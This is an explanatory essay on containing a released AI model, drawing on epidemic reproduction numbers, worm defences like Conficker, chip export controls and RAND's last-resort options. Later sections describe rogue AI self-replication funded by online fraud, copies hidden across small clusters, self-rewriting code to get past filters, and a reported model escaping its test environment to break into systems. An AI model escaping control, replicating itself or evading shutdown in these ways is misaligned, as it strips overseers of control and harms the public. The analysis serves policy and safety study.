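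Fortra could go to court over Cobalt Strike because it owned the program and criminals were using it without a licence. Sliver is free, open-source software, so using it is not piracy, and no owner has a business reason to pursue copies for years. The police can still seize a server used in an attack. Just as an attacker can switch from Cobalt Strike to Sliver, one who gives up a withdrawn AI model could move to another open-weight model that is nearly as good.

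### Casual and determined users

Most people who lose access to a model don't search for long. They depend on others to host it, explain it and make it work with ordinary software. If all the well-known sites remove a model, many of them will give up or choose a different one. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was easy to replace because the substitute was on the same site and a stranger supplied the link.

Determined users keep their own copies. They include criminals who can set up another server, hobbyists who object to models disappearing, and government agencies, which will presumably have saved any model they want on the day it came out. Removing public copies hardly affects these users, so it can't do much about a danger that comes from a few committed attackers, as the earlier accounting of harm showed.

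The two groups are connected, however. On the 4chan board, people who couldn't make images themselves posted a photograph and waited for a more skilled user to do it. One of these skilled users produced 780 images and videos in 41 days. A removal that stopped every requester from running a model but missed this person would have left much of the supply in place. But the skilled users are few and active, so investigators could start with them.

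A ban on possession goes further than removal because it applies to copies on private disks. In February 2025 the British government announced plans to make it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess an AI tool designed to produce child abuse images. The police would still have to find the files, but the threat of prison could persuade casual users to delete them. Such a law is easiest to justify for a model with no legitimate purpose, and would be much harder to apply to a general language model that thousands of companies use for ordinary work.

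Cobalt Strike was also easier to police than a model would be, because it has to communicate over the internet to control a victim's computer, and investigators can scan for its servers. They have nothing to scan for when someone runs a model on a home computer and asks it for advice. The Cobalt Strike campaign is a closer guide to what responders could do about criminals who sell access to a stripped model, since their customers have to be able to reach it.

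The largest language models are harder to store and share than image add-ons because their files are much bigger. An add-on is often a few hundred megabytes or less, so a volunteer can store thousands of them, while Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes. If a host paid 5 cents per gigabyte sent, each download would cost it $78, and a thousand would cost $78,000. Some hosts pay much less, and a torrent spreads the cost among the people sharing the file. But few hobbyists would keep a file that size available for years, and an attempt to remove it from the big hosts would have a better chance than Civitai had. That advantage disappears if someone produces a much smaller model with the same dangerous ability.

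## What epidemics and computer worms show about when spread can be stopped

After a host removes a model, people who have copies can still pass them on. The model keeps spreading if each copy leads, on average, to more than one new copy. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for infections, and computer scientists later borrowed their mathematics to study worms, programs that copy themselves between machines without anyone's help.

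### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1. If R is 2, ten cases lead to 20 new ones, then 40, then 80. If R is 0.5, ten cases lead to five, then two or three, and the outbreak soon dies out.

A response can therefore stop an outbreak without preventing every infection. If R starts at 3, preventing a little more than two thirds of infections is enough. But responders have to keep R below 1 until the last case is over, or the outbreak will start growing again.

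The speed of an outbreak also depends on the generation time, which is the average interval between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. Early in an outbreak:

doubling time ≈ 0.69 × generation time ÷ (R − 1)

With R at 3, cases double roughly every three and a half days if the generation time is ten days, and about every day if it is three days, which gives health officials much less time to find infected people.

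### Visible and hidden cases

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, asked when health officials could stop a new disease without a vaccine or treatment. They considered two measures: isolating people who have symptoms, and tracing and quarantining their contacts. Success depends on R and on θ (theta), the share of transmission that comes from people who have no symptoms yet or never develop any. If isolation prevents a fraction ε (epsilon) of the transmission from people with symptoms, then:

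R after isolation = R × [1 − ε(1 − θ)]

Here 1 − θ is the share of transmission that officials can see, and isolation removes the fraction ε of that share. Suppose R is 3 and isolation is 90 percent effective:

if θ = 0.1: 3 × [1 − 0.9 × 0.9] = 0.57, and the outbreak dies out

if θ = 0.5: 3 × [1 − 0.9 × 0.5] = 1.65, and the outbreak grows

In the second case, each person infects an average of 1.5 others before anyone can tell they are infectious, so even perfect isolation would leave R at 1.5. Perfect isolation can stop the spread only if θ is less than 1/R, where R is the value without isolation.

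Fraser and colleagues estimated R and θ for four diseases from earlier studies. The last column below applies their formula to those estimates.

| Disease | R | θ | Highest R that 90 percent effective isolation could control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 in Hong Kong | Below 11% | At least 5.0 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | 3.6 to 10 |
| Pandemic influenza | Below 21 | 30 to 50% | 1.8 to 2.7 |
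| HIV | Above 1, up to about 5 | Above 80% | At most 1.2 |

Smallpox spreads more easily than SARS, so isolation alone might fail. But most transmission happens after the rash appears, and Fraser and colleagues predict that isolation and effective contact tracing together would stop an outbreak. HIV spreads less easily than smallpox but is much harder to control this way, because people can pass it on for years before they become ill.

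Contact tracing helps because it finds people before they have symptoms. When isolation was more than 90 percent effective, adding tracing could cut transmission by up to another factor of four. Tracing made little difference when θ was very high. These are best-case results because the simulations assumed that officials immediately traced every contact of an isolated patient.

Delays have the same effect as a higher θ. If a patient waits two days before going to hospital, isolation can't prevent the infections from those two days, even though the patient had symptoms.

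The hidden share should rise whenever officials get better at controlling visible cases, as *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* points out. In the first example above, hidden transmission accounts for 0.3 of the original R of 3, or 10 percent. After isolation it still accounts for 0.3, but R has fallen to 0.57, so the hidden share is 53 percent. If transmission late in an outbreak is mostly hidden, the response may therefore be working well.

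### Why SARS ended and COVID-19 did not

SARS killed about 800 people in 2003 before health authorities contained it. The amount of virus in patients peaked five to ten days after they fell ill, and detailed studies of case clusters had found no confirmed transmission from people without symptoms. Hospitals therefore had several days to isolate a patient before the most infectious period. In Hong Kong, many patients at first waited too long to seek care. Public announcements encouraged them to come sooner and the delays shortened, though waits of two days or more persisted.

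The world was also fortunate that SARS was only moderately contagious. Fraser and colleagues attribute its containment to both the traits of the disease and the response, and add that a few "superspreading" events caused a large proportion of cases. Isolating the patients behind those events early would have made the outbreak much smaller.

COVID-19 spread largely through people who didn't know they had it. *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* estimated θ, the share of transmission that didn't come from people with symptoms, at 0.62 (plausible range 0.50 to 0.92). At that value, perfect isolation of people with symptoms would have stopped the epidemic only if R, the average number of people each case infects, were below 1.6. Most early estimates of R were 2 or higher. *The implications of silent transmission for the control of COVID-19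 outbreaks* attributed slightly more than half of transmission to people without symptoms. In its simulations, immediately isolating everyone with symptoms still left more than a quarter of the population infected.

Governments had to add measures that didn't rely on symptoms. Mass testing found infected people who felt well, phone apps sped up contact tracing with mixed success, and lockdowns reduced contact between everyone. Hidden transmission is less of an obstacle to measures like lockdowns. *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention* shows that if two outbreaks are growing equally fast, the one with more transmission early in each infection has the lower R, so a smaller uniform cut in everyone's contacts is enough to stop it.

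Whether COVID-19 is now under control depends on the definition. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aims: eliminating a disease from an area, keeping R below 1, and keeping severe cases at a manageable level. Several countries, including New Zealand and China, pursued elimination for a time. The virus still circulates worldwide, but vaccination has arguably kept severe cases manageable in many places. Once an AI model has been published, responders can't eliminate it, but they could still slow its spread or keep the harm manageable.

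### How fast a worm can spread

On 19 July 2001, a worm called Code Red v2 began spreading through a known flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Each infected machine contacted random internet addresses and infected any vulnerable machine it found. The worm infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours, and at its peak it infected 2,000 a minute.

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), describe such a worm with a standard equation from epidemiology. If i is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, then:

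growth of i per second = β × i × (1 − i)

Growth is slow at first because few machines are spreading the worm, and slow at the end because few are left to infect. The contact rate, β, is the number of vulnerable machines that each infected one reaches per second:

β = probes per second × vulnerable machines ÷ possible addresses

Moore and colleagues simulated a worm that made each infected machine probe ten addresses a second out of about 4.3 billion, of which 360,000 belonged to vulnerable machines. This makes β about 0.00084 per second, so an infected machine finds its first victim after about 20 minutes on average. The number of infected machines doubles about every 14 minutes, because newly infected machines start probing too.

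The real Code Red was slower. It infected 360,000 machines in 14 hours, which is about 18.5 doublings from a single machine, or one every 45 minutes on average. The early doublings must have been faster, since growth slows towards the end. Slammer, a worm released in January 2003, doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first and infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

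People can't repair machines as fast as a worm spreads. After Code Red, it took 16 days for most owners to fix the flaw, and thousands still hadn't done so after six weeks. Moore and colleagues therefore studied whether automatic blocking on the network could contain a worm until machines could be repaired.

### What it would take to stop Code Red

They tested two kinds of blocking. With blacklisting, the network blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected. With content filtering, it blocks any traffic containing the worm's code, wherever it comes from. The reaction time is the time taken to detect the infection, tell everyone in the system and start blocking.

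Moore and colleagues ran each simulation at least 100 times and measured how many vulnerable machines the worm had infected after 24 hours. They reported a bad case, the level of infection that 95 percent of runs did not exceed, instead of the average. A worm that happens to find a few vulnerable machines early can spread much faster than average, and a defence designed for the average would often fail.

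If the whole internet took part, blacklisting kept infections to 1 percent as long as the reaction time was under 20 minutes. That limit follows from the reproduction number, R. An infected machine finds about one victim every 20 minutes until the network blocks it, so blocking it after 15 minutes makes R about 0.75, and blocking it after 30 makes R about 1.5.

Content filtering could take up to two hours, because a description of the code taken from one infected machine blocks every copy. Filtering loses this advantage if the worm keeps rewriting its own code. If every copy were different, defenders would need a new description for each infected machine, and filtering would work no better than blacklisting.

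Faster worms leave much less time to respond. Against a worm sending 100 probes a second, blacklisting had to begin within three minutes to keep infections to 10 percent, and content filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 probes a second, even content filtering had to begin within about two minutes.

These results assume that every network takes part. Moore and colleagues used a map of the real internet to test partial coverage with the same two-hour reaction time. When three quarters of customer networks filtered traffic at their own borders, the worm still infected more than 25 percent of vulnerable machines. Filtering by the 40 best-connected internet providers kept infections below 5 percent. Big providers carry traffic between other networks, so the ten largest alone could intercept almost 90 percent of the paths the worm might take.

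A worm ten times as fast as Code Red could infect 18 percent of vulnerable machines even if the 100 largest internet providers reacted in less than a second. Those providers covered 99.7 percent of the paths between networks, but the worm could spread through the remaining paths. A response can tolerate more gaps when the spread is slower.

### The group that fought Conficker

In November 2008, a worm called Conficker began infecting Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. One security company estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Conficker eventually infected at least five million machines, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review paid for by the US Department of Homeland Security. Uninstalled patches also helped the WannaCry worm spread in 2017.

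The infected machines formed a botnet, a network of computers that someone else can control. Every day, the machines all generated the same list of 250 website names and tried to contact those sites for instructions. The worm's unknown author could generate the list too, and needed to register only one of the names to send the machines new software.

Researchers soon worked out how the machines generated the list and could predict the names for any future day. Defenders could stop the author from reaching the machines by registering or blocking all 250 names first, but they had to do this every day. If they had an independent 99.9 percent chance of blocking each name, they would miss at least one on 22 percent of days.

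The security company FireEye had recently tried the same method against another botnet, Srizbi. It kept the criminals out for about two weeks, but they regained control when FireEye could no longer afford the registrations. Against Conficker, a small company called Support Intelligence began by registering 500 names a day at its own expense, and some other firms then contributed money.

In early February 2009, researchers met in Atlanta with the FBI, Microsoft, the companies that run .com and other common domains, and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. ICANN waived its fees, and the domain operators began blocking names directly. The Chinese authorities agreed to block names ending in .cn, which was easier to arrange than the group had expected. By the time the group announced itself publicly on 12 February, it had registered every name on the lists for the next ten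 days.

### How Conficker's author responded

The author released a new version within weeks. From 1 April, machines running it would choose from 50,000 names a day, spread over about 110 domains, most of them belonging to individual countries. Each machine would try only 500 of the names, so a single missed name would reach about 1 percent of machines that day. The new version also let infected machines pass updates directly to one another, without a website.

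The group had less than three weeks to get help from more than 100 countries. ICANN had never tried to organise an emergency response on this scale, and some of its contact details were out of date. SecurityWeek noted that most country registries had no formal relationship with ICANN. A few said their national laws didn't allow the blocking. Piscitello (2010), a member of ICANN's security staff, reports in *Conficker Summary and Review* that some registries required a court order. Since the list changed every day, even a one-day delay could leave a gap in the blocking.

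Most of the countries cooperated. Volunteers worked nights and weekends to check the lists, partly because some of the generated names already belonged to legitimate businesses. One was Southwest Airlines, whose website might have received traffic from millions of infected machines on 13 March.

On 10 and 17 March, the group mistakenly failed to register names on the older, shorter lists. Nearly a million machines got the new version, some of them because of these mistakes. On 1 April, the group blocked all the names and nothing happened. About a week later, the worm's author used the direct connections between machines to install a program that frightened people into buying fake antivirus software. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought it, at 50 to 100 dollars each.

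### What the group prevented

Most of the infected machines still had the older versions, and the group kept the author from regaining control of them. Nobody ever used those machines for a large attack. Nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed considered this a success.

That judgement needs some caution, because the review relied on interviews with 15 of the group's own members. Nobody knows what the worm's author planned to do with the botnet, and publicity may have deterred them as much as the blocking did. According to the review, the worm's author didn't seem to have tried very hard. Several members thought a determined opponent would eventually have found a gap.

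Blocking the names also did nothing to stop the worm from infecting more machines or to remove it from those already infected. The group's director, Rodney Joffe, summed up the result in Help Net Security's *Conficker* by saying "the operation was a complete success, unfortunately the patient died". Members described their cleanup efforts as a failure, and by Piscitello's account about seven million machines were still infected in October 2009.

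### The machines that stayed infected

Infected machines kept trying to contact the blocked names, so the group could count them. Asghari and colleagues used these records to follow infections in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. The number of infected machines peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the blocking began. It then fell by 37 percent a year in the median country and by 23 percent a year in some of the slowest. Almost a million machines were still infected after six years, although the worm's author had long abandoned them.

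At 37 percent a year, a million infected machines would take about 30 years to fall to one.

Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers find and clean infected machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries did better than the rest at cleaning up the Conficker worm. Providers may have ignored Conficker because they thought it was harmless once its author had lost control of it. But machines that nobody had cleaned were often open to other attackers. Of the internet addresses linked to GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, 15 percent also appeared in records of Conficker infections, or 6 percent when the addresses were matched day by day.

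The cleanup of the Conficker worm is discouraging for anyone hoping to remove an AI model from circulation. Defenders had free removal tools, a list of infected addresses and owners who presumably wanted the worm gone, but the cleanup still took longer than many people took to replace their old computers.

### What carries over to AI models

Responders to a loose model would also have to notice it and act before many people had copies. They would have more time than responders to the Slammer worm had, because a model as large as Kimi K3 takes hours to download. The same delay would slow a self-copying AI system of that size. A much smaller model could spread far faster.

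The worm simulations also support working with a few large intermediaries. In the simulations, forty internet providers did more to stop Code Red than thousands of customer networks, because so much traffic passed through the providers. Removing a model from the biggest hosting sites could have a similar effect, but only if people didn't quickly move to smaller ones.

Privately shared copies are like hidden cases of a disease. Suppose each holder of a model leads to three more, and hosting sites can stop 90 percent of public sharing but no private sharing. If a tenth of sharing is private, R falls to 0.57 and the number of new copies dwindles. If half is private, R falls only to 1.65 and the model keeps spreading. These figures are the same as in the disease example. Nobody has measured how many new holders each holder of a real AI model leads to, or how much of the sharing is private.

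Most people also get a model from a hosting site rather than from another user, so one popular page can account for thousands of new copies, much like a superspreading event in an epidemic. Removing the page could cut R sharply, but R would rise again if someone posted the model on another popular site.

### Where the comparison breaks down

People who catch SARS stop spreading it when they recover or die, but someone who downloads a model can keep it indefinitely. Suppose 1,000 people have a model when responders reduce R to 0.57. Those people lead to 570 new holders, who lead to 325 more, and so on, until the spread stops at about 2,330 holders in total. An epidemic would then be over, but all 2,330 people could still use the model.

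Public announcements are also less likely to work when people want the thing being contained. Hong Kong's worked because sick people had a reason to go to hospital, and computer owners have a reason to remove a worm, but someone who deliberately downloaded a dangerous model has no such reason to report it. A public warning could even tell more people what to look for. When Civitai announced its ban on models of real people, users rushed to save copies, which probably increased R for a while.

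An opponent can also adapt to the response. Viruses can do this only through random mutation and selection. The Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus, for example, caused a surge of cases in Britain, and the government had to impose stricter measures. Conficker's author could adapt deliberately, because the defenders had announced their response in a press release. Within weeks, the author had multiplied the number of domain names by 200 and added a way to update infected machines without them. Piscitello concluded that blocking lists of names doesn't scale, since an attacker can easily lengthen the list and every extra name means more work for the defenders.

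A capable AI system running outside anyone's control might adapt in the same way without a human author. It could rewrite its own code to get past filters, or set up a second means of communication before it lost the first. People who share a banned model can already adapt in simpler ways, by altering the file or moving to private groups. Responders should therefore expect any measure to work best the first time, and should have the next one ready before they use the first.

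## Can a released model be denied computers and networks?

Anyone with a saved copy of a model still needs computers to run it, and a large model needs specialised chips to run well. Supporters of containment think the companies that own most of those chips can deny them to users of a dangerous model. Critics such as Barnett reply that a user needs too few chips for anyone to notice. Which side is right depends largely on the model's size and how heavily it is used, because serving ten thousand customers takes far more hardware than answering one person's few questions.

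### What one copy of Kimi K3 needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit into the fast memory attached to AI chips. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of this memory, compared with 80 for the older H100. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights would fill about ten H200s, and the published files, which are slightly larger, would need 12:

1,560 gigabytes ÷ 141 gigabytes ≈ 11.1 chips

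A user would therefore need two eight-chip servers. That would leave almost 700 gigabytes for working memory, where the model keeps intermediate results for the text it is handling. Each extra user takes up more of this space, which is probably one reason Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, though a small gang could use fewer.

Few open models are harder to run than Kimi K3. Shortly before the weights came out, thezvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that it was the largest open model so far, that it was slow, and that many of its gains came from its size. So for now, the most capable open models also tend to need the most hardware.

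A user can run the model on less hardware by compressing it. Kimi K3 stores each weight in 4 bits, and rounding the weights to 2 bits would shrink the files to about 0.8 terabytes, which fits on one server. Such coarse rounding usually makes a model worse, but a criminal may accept the worse performance.

A patient user may not need a server. The weights can stay on an ordinary drive while the computer reads in the parts it needs for each token. A fast drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so reading all of Kimi K3's files takes almost four minutes. Many large models use only a small share of their weights for each token. If that share were 2 percent, a token would take about 4.5 seconds and a 1,000-token answer about an hour and a quarter. That is too slow to run a business, but someone who wanted a few answers about a pathogen could leave the computer on overnight.

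### How long a hardware barrier might last

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the whole fall came from smaller models, the memory needed to match Kimi K3 would shrink at the same rate:

after one year: 1,560 ÷ 13 = 120 gigabytes, or one data-centre chip

after two years: 1,560 ÷ 13² ≈ 9 gigabytes, or a gaming computer

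This is almost certainly too fast, because costs also fall when chips get cheaper, software uses them more efficiently or sellers accept lower profits. If memory needs fell only 3.6-fold a year, they would take four years to reach 9 gigabytes. So the barrier might last two to four years for abilities at Kimi K3's level. Toner estimates that a task takes a couple of years to move from a world-class cluster to a gaming chip, which is at the short end of that range.

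The barrier could last longer for some dangerous abilities, because a small model may match a large one on a benchmark and still do worse at long, unfamiliar work, such as planning an attack on a power company.

Kimi K3 will always need about as much memory as it does now, so controls on large servers will continue to hinder people who want to run it. But hardly anybody will need Kimi K3 once somebody publishes a smaller model that can do the same things. By then, developers will also have published larger, more capable models. Hardware limits are therefore most useful against the newest abilities, for a few years at a time.

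### Companies that sell access

Most users of open models don't own servers, and many pay a company to run the model for them. Chinese models accounted for about 61 percent of the text that OpenRouter processed in mid-2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, and most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

A company that sells inference chooses which models to offer, so it knows what it is running. It can drop a dangerous model for all its customers within hours, or keep the model and screen users' requests, as the developer of a hosted model would. If the seven companies that offered Kimi K3 on its first day had all refused to host it, casual users would have had to rent servers or wait for another company to offer it.

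Cloud companies that rent out bare machines know less about what runs on them, because the customer installs the software. They could search customers' drives for the fingerprints of banned files, but encryption would defeat this and law-abiding customers would object. A version of Kimi K3 without safeguards also uses the same hardware, and uses it the same way, as the original, which thousands of businesses run for ordinary work.

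A ban would need to define what it covers. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a US ban on Chinese open models would apply to an American company running one on its own servers, a version improved by an American start-up, or a derivative hosted in Europe. It recommends that regulators target harmful conduct rather than code. That works well enough for fraud, where victims complain and investigators can trace the money, but badly for attacks so destructive that even the first must be prevented.

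People planning serious harm also have the strongest reason to avoid a seller that might read their questions. As with hosting sites, refusing service cuts off many users but may miss the most dangerous ones.

### What export controls can reach

The US government has already used export law to switch off hosted models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards.

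A similar letter to Moonshot would have done nothing about Kimi K3 once thousands of people had the files. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, "but only at the right chokepoints". Controls on the model itself work before publication. China's proposed export rules are an example. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads them as a signal from Beijing that it could cut off the flow of new open models, although it isn't doing so now. After publication, a government has to control either chips, which are physical and come from a small number of factories, or access to chips that somebody else owns.

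As the United States tightened limits on selling advanced AI chips to China in the early 2020s, data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of them. Chinese companies then rented time on those chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to block this access.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a company based in a listed country access to computing power above 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, and names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the listed countries.

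750 chips ÷ 16 chips per copy ≈ 47 copies of Kimi K3

A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips for 46 copies without anyone needing a licence. A criminal group in a country not on the list could rent any number. Officials wrote the rule to stop companies from evading chip controls, and it would need a different design to keep a particular model from running.

Several parts of the rule would still be useful in such a design. Data centres that share work count together towards the threshold, so a customer can't stay under it by splitting a job between two linked sites. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule covers access through an intermediary and applies to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Suppliers must ask who a foreign data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Companies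 that already provide more computing than the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The rule's legal basis is less secure. The Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power fell outside export law, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the department had supported a bill to expand its powers, apparently because it thought its existing powers were not enough. A company challenging the rule could cite both the advice and the department's support for the bill.

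It also arrived late. In October 2023, the department banned exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but left unclear whether the ban covered rented access. The department took about three years to issue an explicit rule on renting, a practice the whole industry knew about. Export policy can also loosen. In January 2026, the department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export certain chips to China and began judging each application separately (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Anyone who wants to use export law against a released model would need most of the rule in place beforehand.

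### Finding the chips

Customer checks are of little use if nobody knows where the chips are. Most AI computing power is in a relatively small number of large data centres, which makes the chips there easier to track. But smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it begins.

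New chips could report their location and stop working if they failed to do so. This would not affect chips already sold. Some governments are starting with disclosure requirements. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to report their chip imports and electricity use.

Tracking AI chips can obstruct training even if some chips are missed, but it would have to be nearly perfect to obstruct use. If the world had 10 million AI chips (an invented figure) and governments tracked 99.9 percent of them, 10,000 would be untracked. Those chips would be hard to combine for a leading training run if they were scattered across many owners, but they would be enough to run 625 copies of Kimi K3.

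Barnett also raises the possibility of limiting the total memory of any unmonitored cluster. The limit is aimed at people who spread a training run over many small clusters, but it would also constrain anyone running a large model. A 1-terabyte limit would keep the published form of Kimi K3 off such a cluster, but not a version compressed to 2 bits. Ordinary drives are also too common to control.

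Even a complete register of chips would not show what people were running on them. A model with its safeguards removed, running on a registered server, looks like any other customer's work until somebody reports an attack.

### Stopping a business and stopping a person

Whether these measures work depends mostly on how much computing the harmful use requires:

| User | Hardware for a model of Kimi K3's size | What responders can do |
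|---|---|---|
| A business selling a stripped model to thousands of people | Hundreds of chips | Cut off its servers, payments and website |
| A criminal group running its own copy | About 16 chips | Close its account each time they find it |
| One patient person | One computer with a large drive | Almost nothing through hardware |

Hardware limits should therefore work best against harms that grow with the amount of computing. Fraud is one example, because a gang that can hold 10,000 conversations at once will find more victims than one that can hold ten. Research into more powerful AI is another, perhaps more important, example. Barnett fears that a released model could help somebody develop a more dangerous successor, but that would probably need many copies working together for months, so a group limited to 16 chips would make much slower progress than one with 10,000.

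Limits on computing power help least when someone needs only a few good answers from a model, as a person making a biological weapon might. A government that focused only on controlling chips would miss that person.

### A system that pays its own way

An AI system with no owner would have to obtain the same chips itself. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described how this could happen in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). A system would obtain its own weights, earn money through means such as online fraud, and use the money to pay for more chips. It would then start new copies that did the same. METR doubted that the authorities could shut down the copies if they were spread over many small, hidden clusters.

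Rent limits how large the population could get. At 4 dollars per chip-hour, one copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 costs:

16 chips × $4 × 8,760 hours ≈ $560,000 a year

If the system earned 10 million dollars a year from fraud, it could pay for 17 copies. A smaller model that ran on one chip for 2 dollars an hour would cost about $17,500 a year, so the same income would pay for 570 copies. In both cases, there could be more working agents than copies, because one loaded copy can handle many tasks at once. These figures are illustrations, since nobody knows what such a system could earn.

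The population grows only while each copy brings in more than it costs, which is equivalent to a reproduction number above 1. Banks that block fraudulent transfers would therefore slow its growth even if they didn't know it existed. The system would also compete with human criminals who had similar models and could sign contracts or meet a supplier in person. Copies running on hijacked machines pay no rent, so the population can grow on less income.

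Authorities would struggle to find every cluster if the system ran on many small ones. If it had 100 clusters and police had a 95 percent chance of finding each one, they would miss five on average and have less than a 1 percent chance of finding them all. If the remaining clusters then doubled in number every month, there would be 100 again in a little over four months.

Still, the second time, the police would have payment records, the names used to rent machines and examples of the system's behaviour, which cloud companies could look for. Chips also fail and go out of date, so a hidden population would have to keep buying new ones, perhaps from sellers who had begun to check their customers. A determined campaign might keep the population small for years without getting rid of it.

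### Can current models do this?

Researchers usually test the necessary abilities one at a time. The tests in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* include opening a cloud account, getting past a simple identity check, and copying a model's weights to another server despite security measures. One task requires an AI agent to set up working copies of itself that can make further copies. A system in the real world would have to do all of this in sequence, with people trying to stop it. If it had an 80 percent chance of completing each of five steps, it would complete all five about a third of the time.

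In March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reported that AI systems had already copied themselves without help in experiments. That August, *The AI Risk Spectrum* still described models as well short of the capabilities needed to survive independently. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded half the time at software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, while independent survival was estimated to require success at tasks lasting weeks.

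That judgement is now out of date. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites METR's finding that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. From August 2025 to December 2026, that would be four doublings:

2 hours 17 minutes × 2⁴ ≈ 36.5 hours

This is nearly a full working week, and at the same pace it would pass two by the middle of 2027. Task length is a rough guide because, to survive, a system would also have to recover from mistakes and avoid attention, which most software tests don't measure.

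The same paper, published in May 2026, tested whether agents could break into computers and install working copies of themselves there. Some succeeded, all of them using publicly available models. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* reports those percentages as the success rates of the strongest models in Palisade Research's tests. So someone who wanted to start a self-copying agent could do it with a model anyone can download.

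In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had escaped a restricted test environment, reached the open internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days later. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to halt them. That ability would help while the system still runs on the developer's machines. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch was close to impossible, and compared it to shutting down the global internet.

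### RAND's last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study by the American research organisation RAND, examines three measures, including shutting down the internet. The United States might be able to take these measures alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. The study assumes that an AI system has spread around the world or soon will, and that it poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government.

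The least destructive option is specialised AI software, a kind of measure that Gruetzemacher puts in the lowest class of an escalation ladder. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would search for the rogue system and delete it. Both would have to break into computers, stay there, and adapt as the rogue system did.

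A government could give software built to fight the rogue system whole data centres to run on, which might be a decisive advantage because the rogue system would have to find machines wherever it could. But tight human control could leave the government's software too limited to win, and without that control it could become a second rogue system. A built-in off switch would also be risky, because the rogue system might find it and use it.

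Shutting down the internet would slow the system's spread and make it harder for copies to work together. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it:

- Disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers and nine of them have headquarters in the United States, which makes this the most practical of the three. Because other computers keep copies of the directory, most lookups would probably continue for about a day. The larger problem is that the directory exists for people's convenience, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses.
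- Stopping the largest network companies from telling one another where to send traffic. The government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably outside the United States. The system might also find routes through smaller networks.
- Physically disconnecting the places where networks meet and the cables under the sea. Closing the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as satellites and private links, so some connections would survive.

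Shutting down the internet would severely harm people, because banking, traffic control, the emergency services and the control systems of power and water companies all rely on it to some degree. Responders would also have to hunt down the remaining copies without the network they normally use to coordinate.

The last option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which means detonating nuclear weapons in space so that the resulting burst of energy damages electronics on the ground. The pulse produces high voltages in wires and circuits, and long cables pick up the most energy. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would produce a strong field over about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

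15 million ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations

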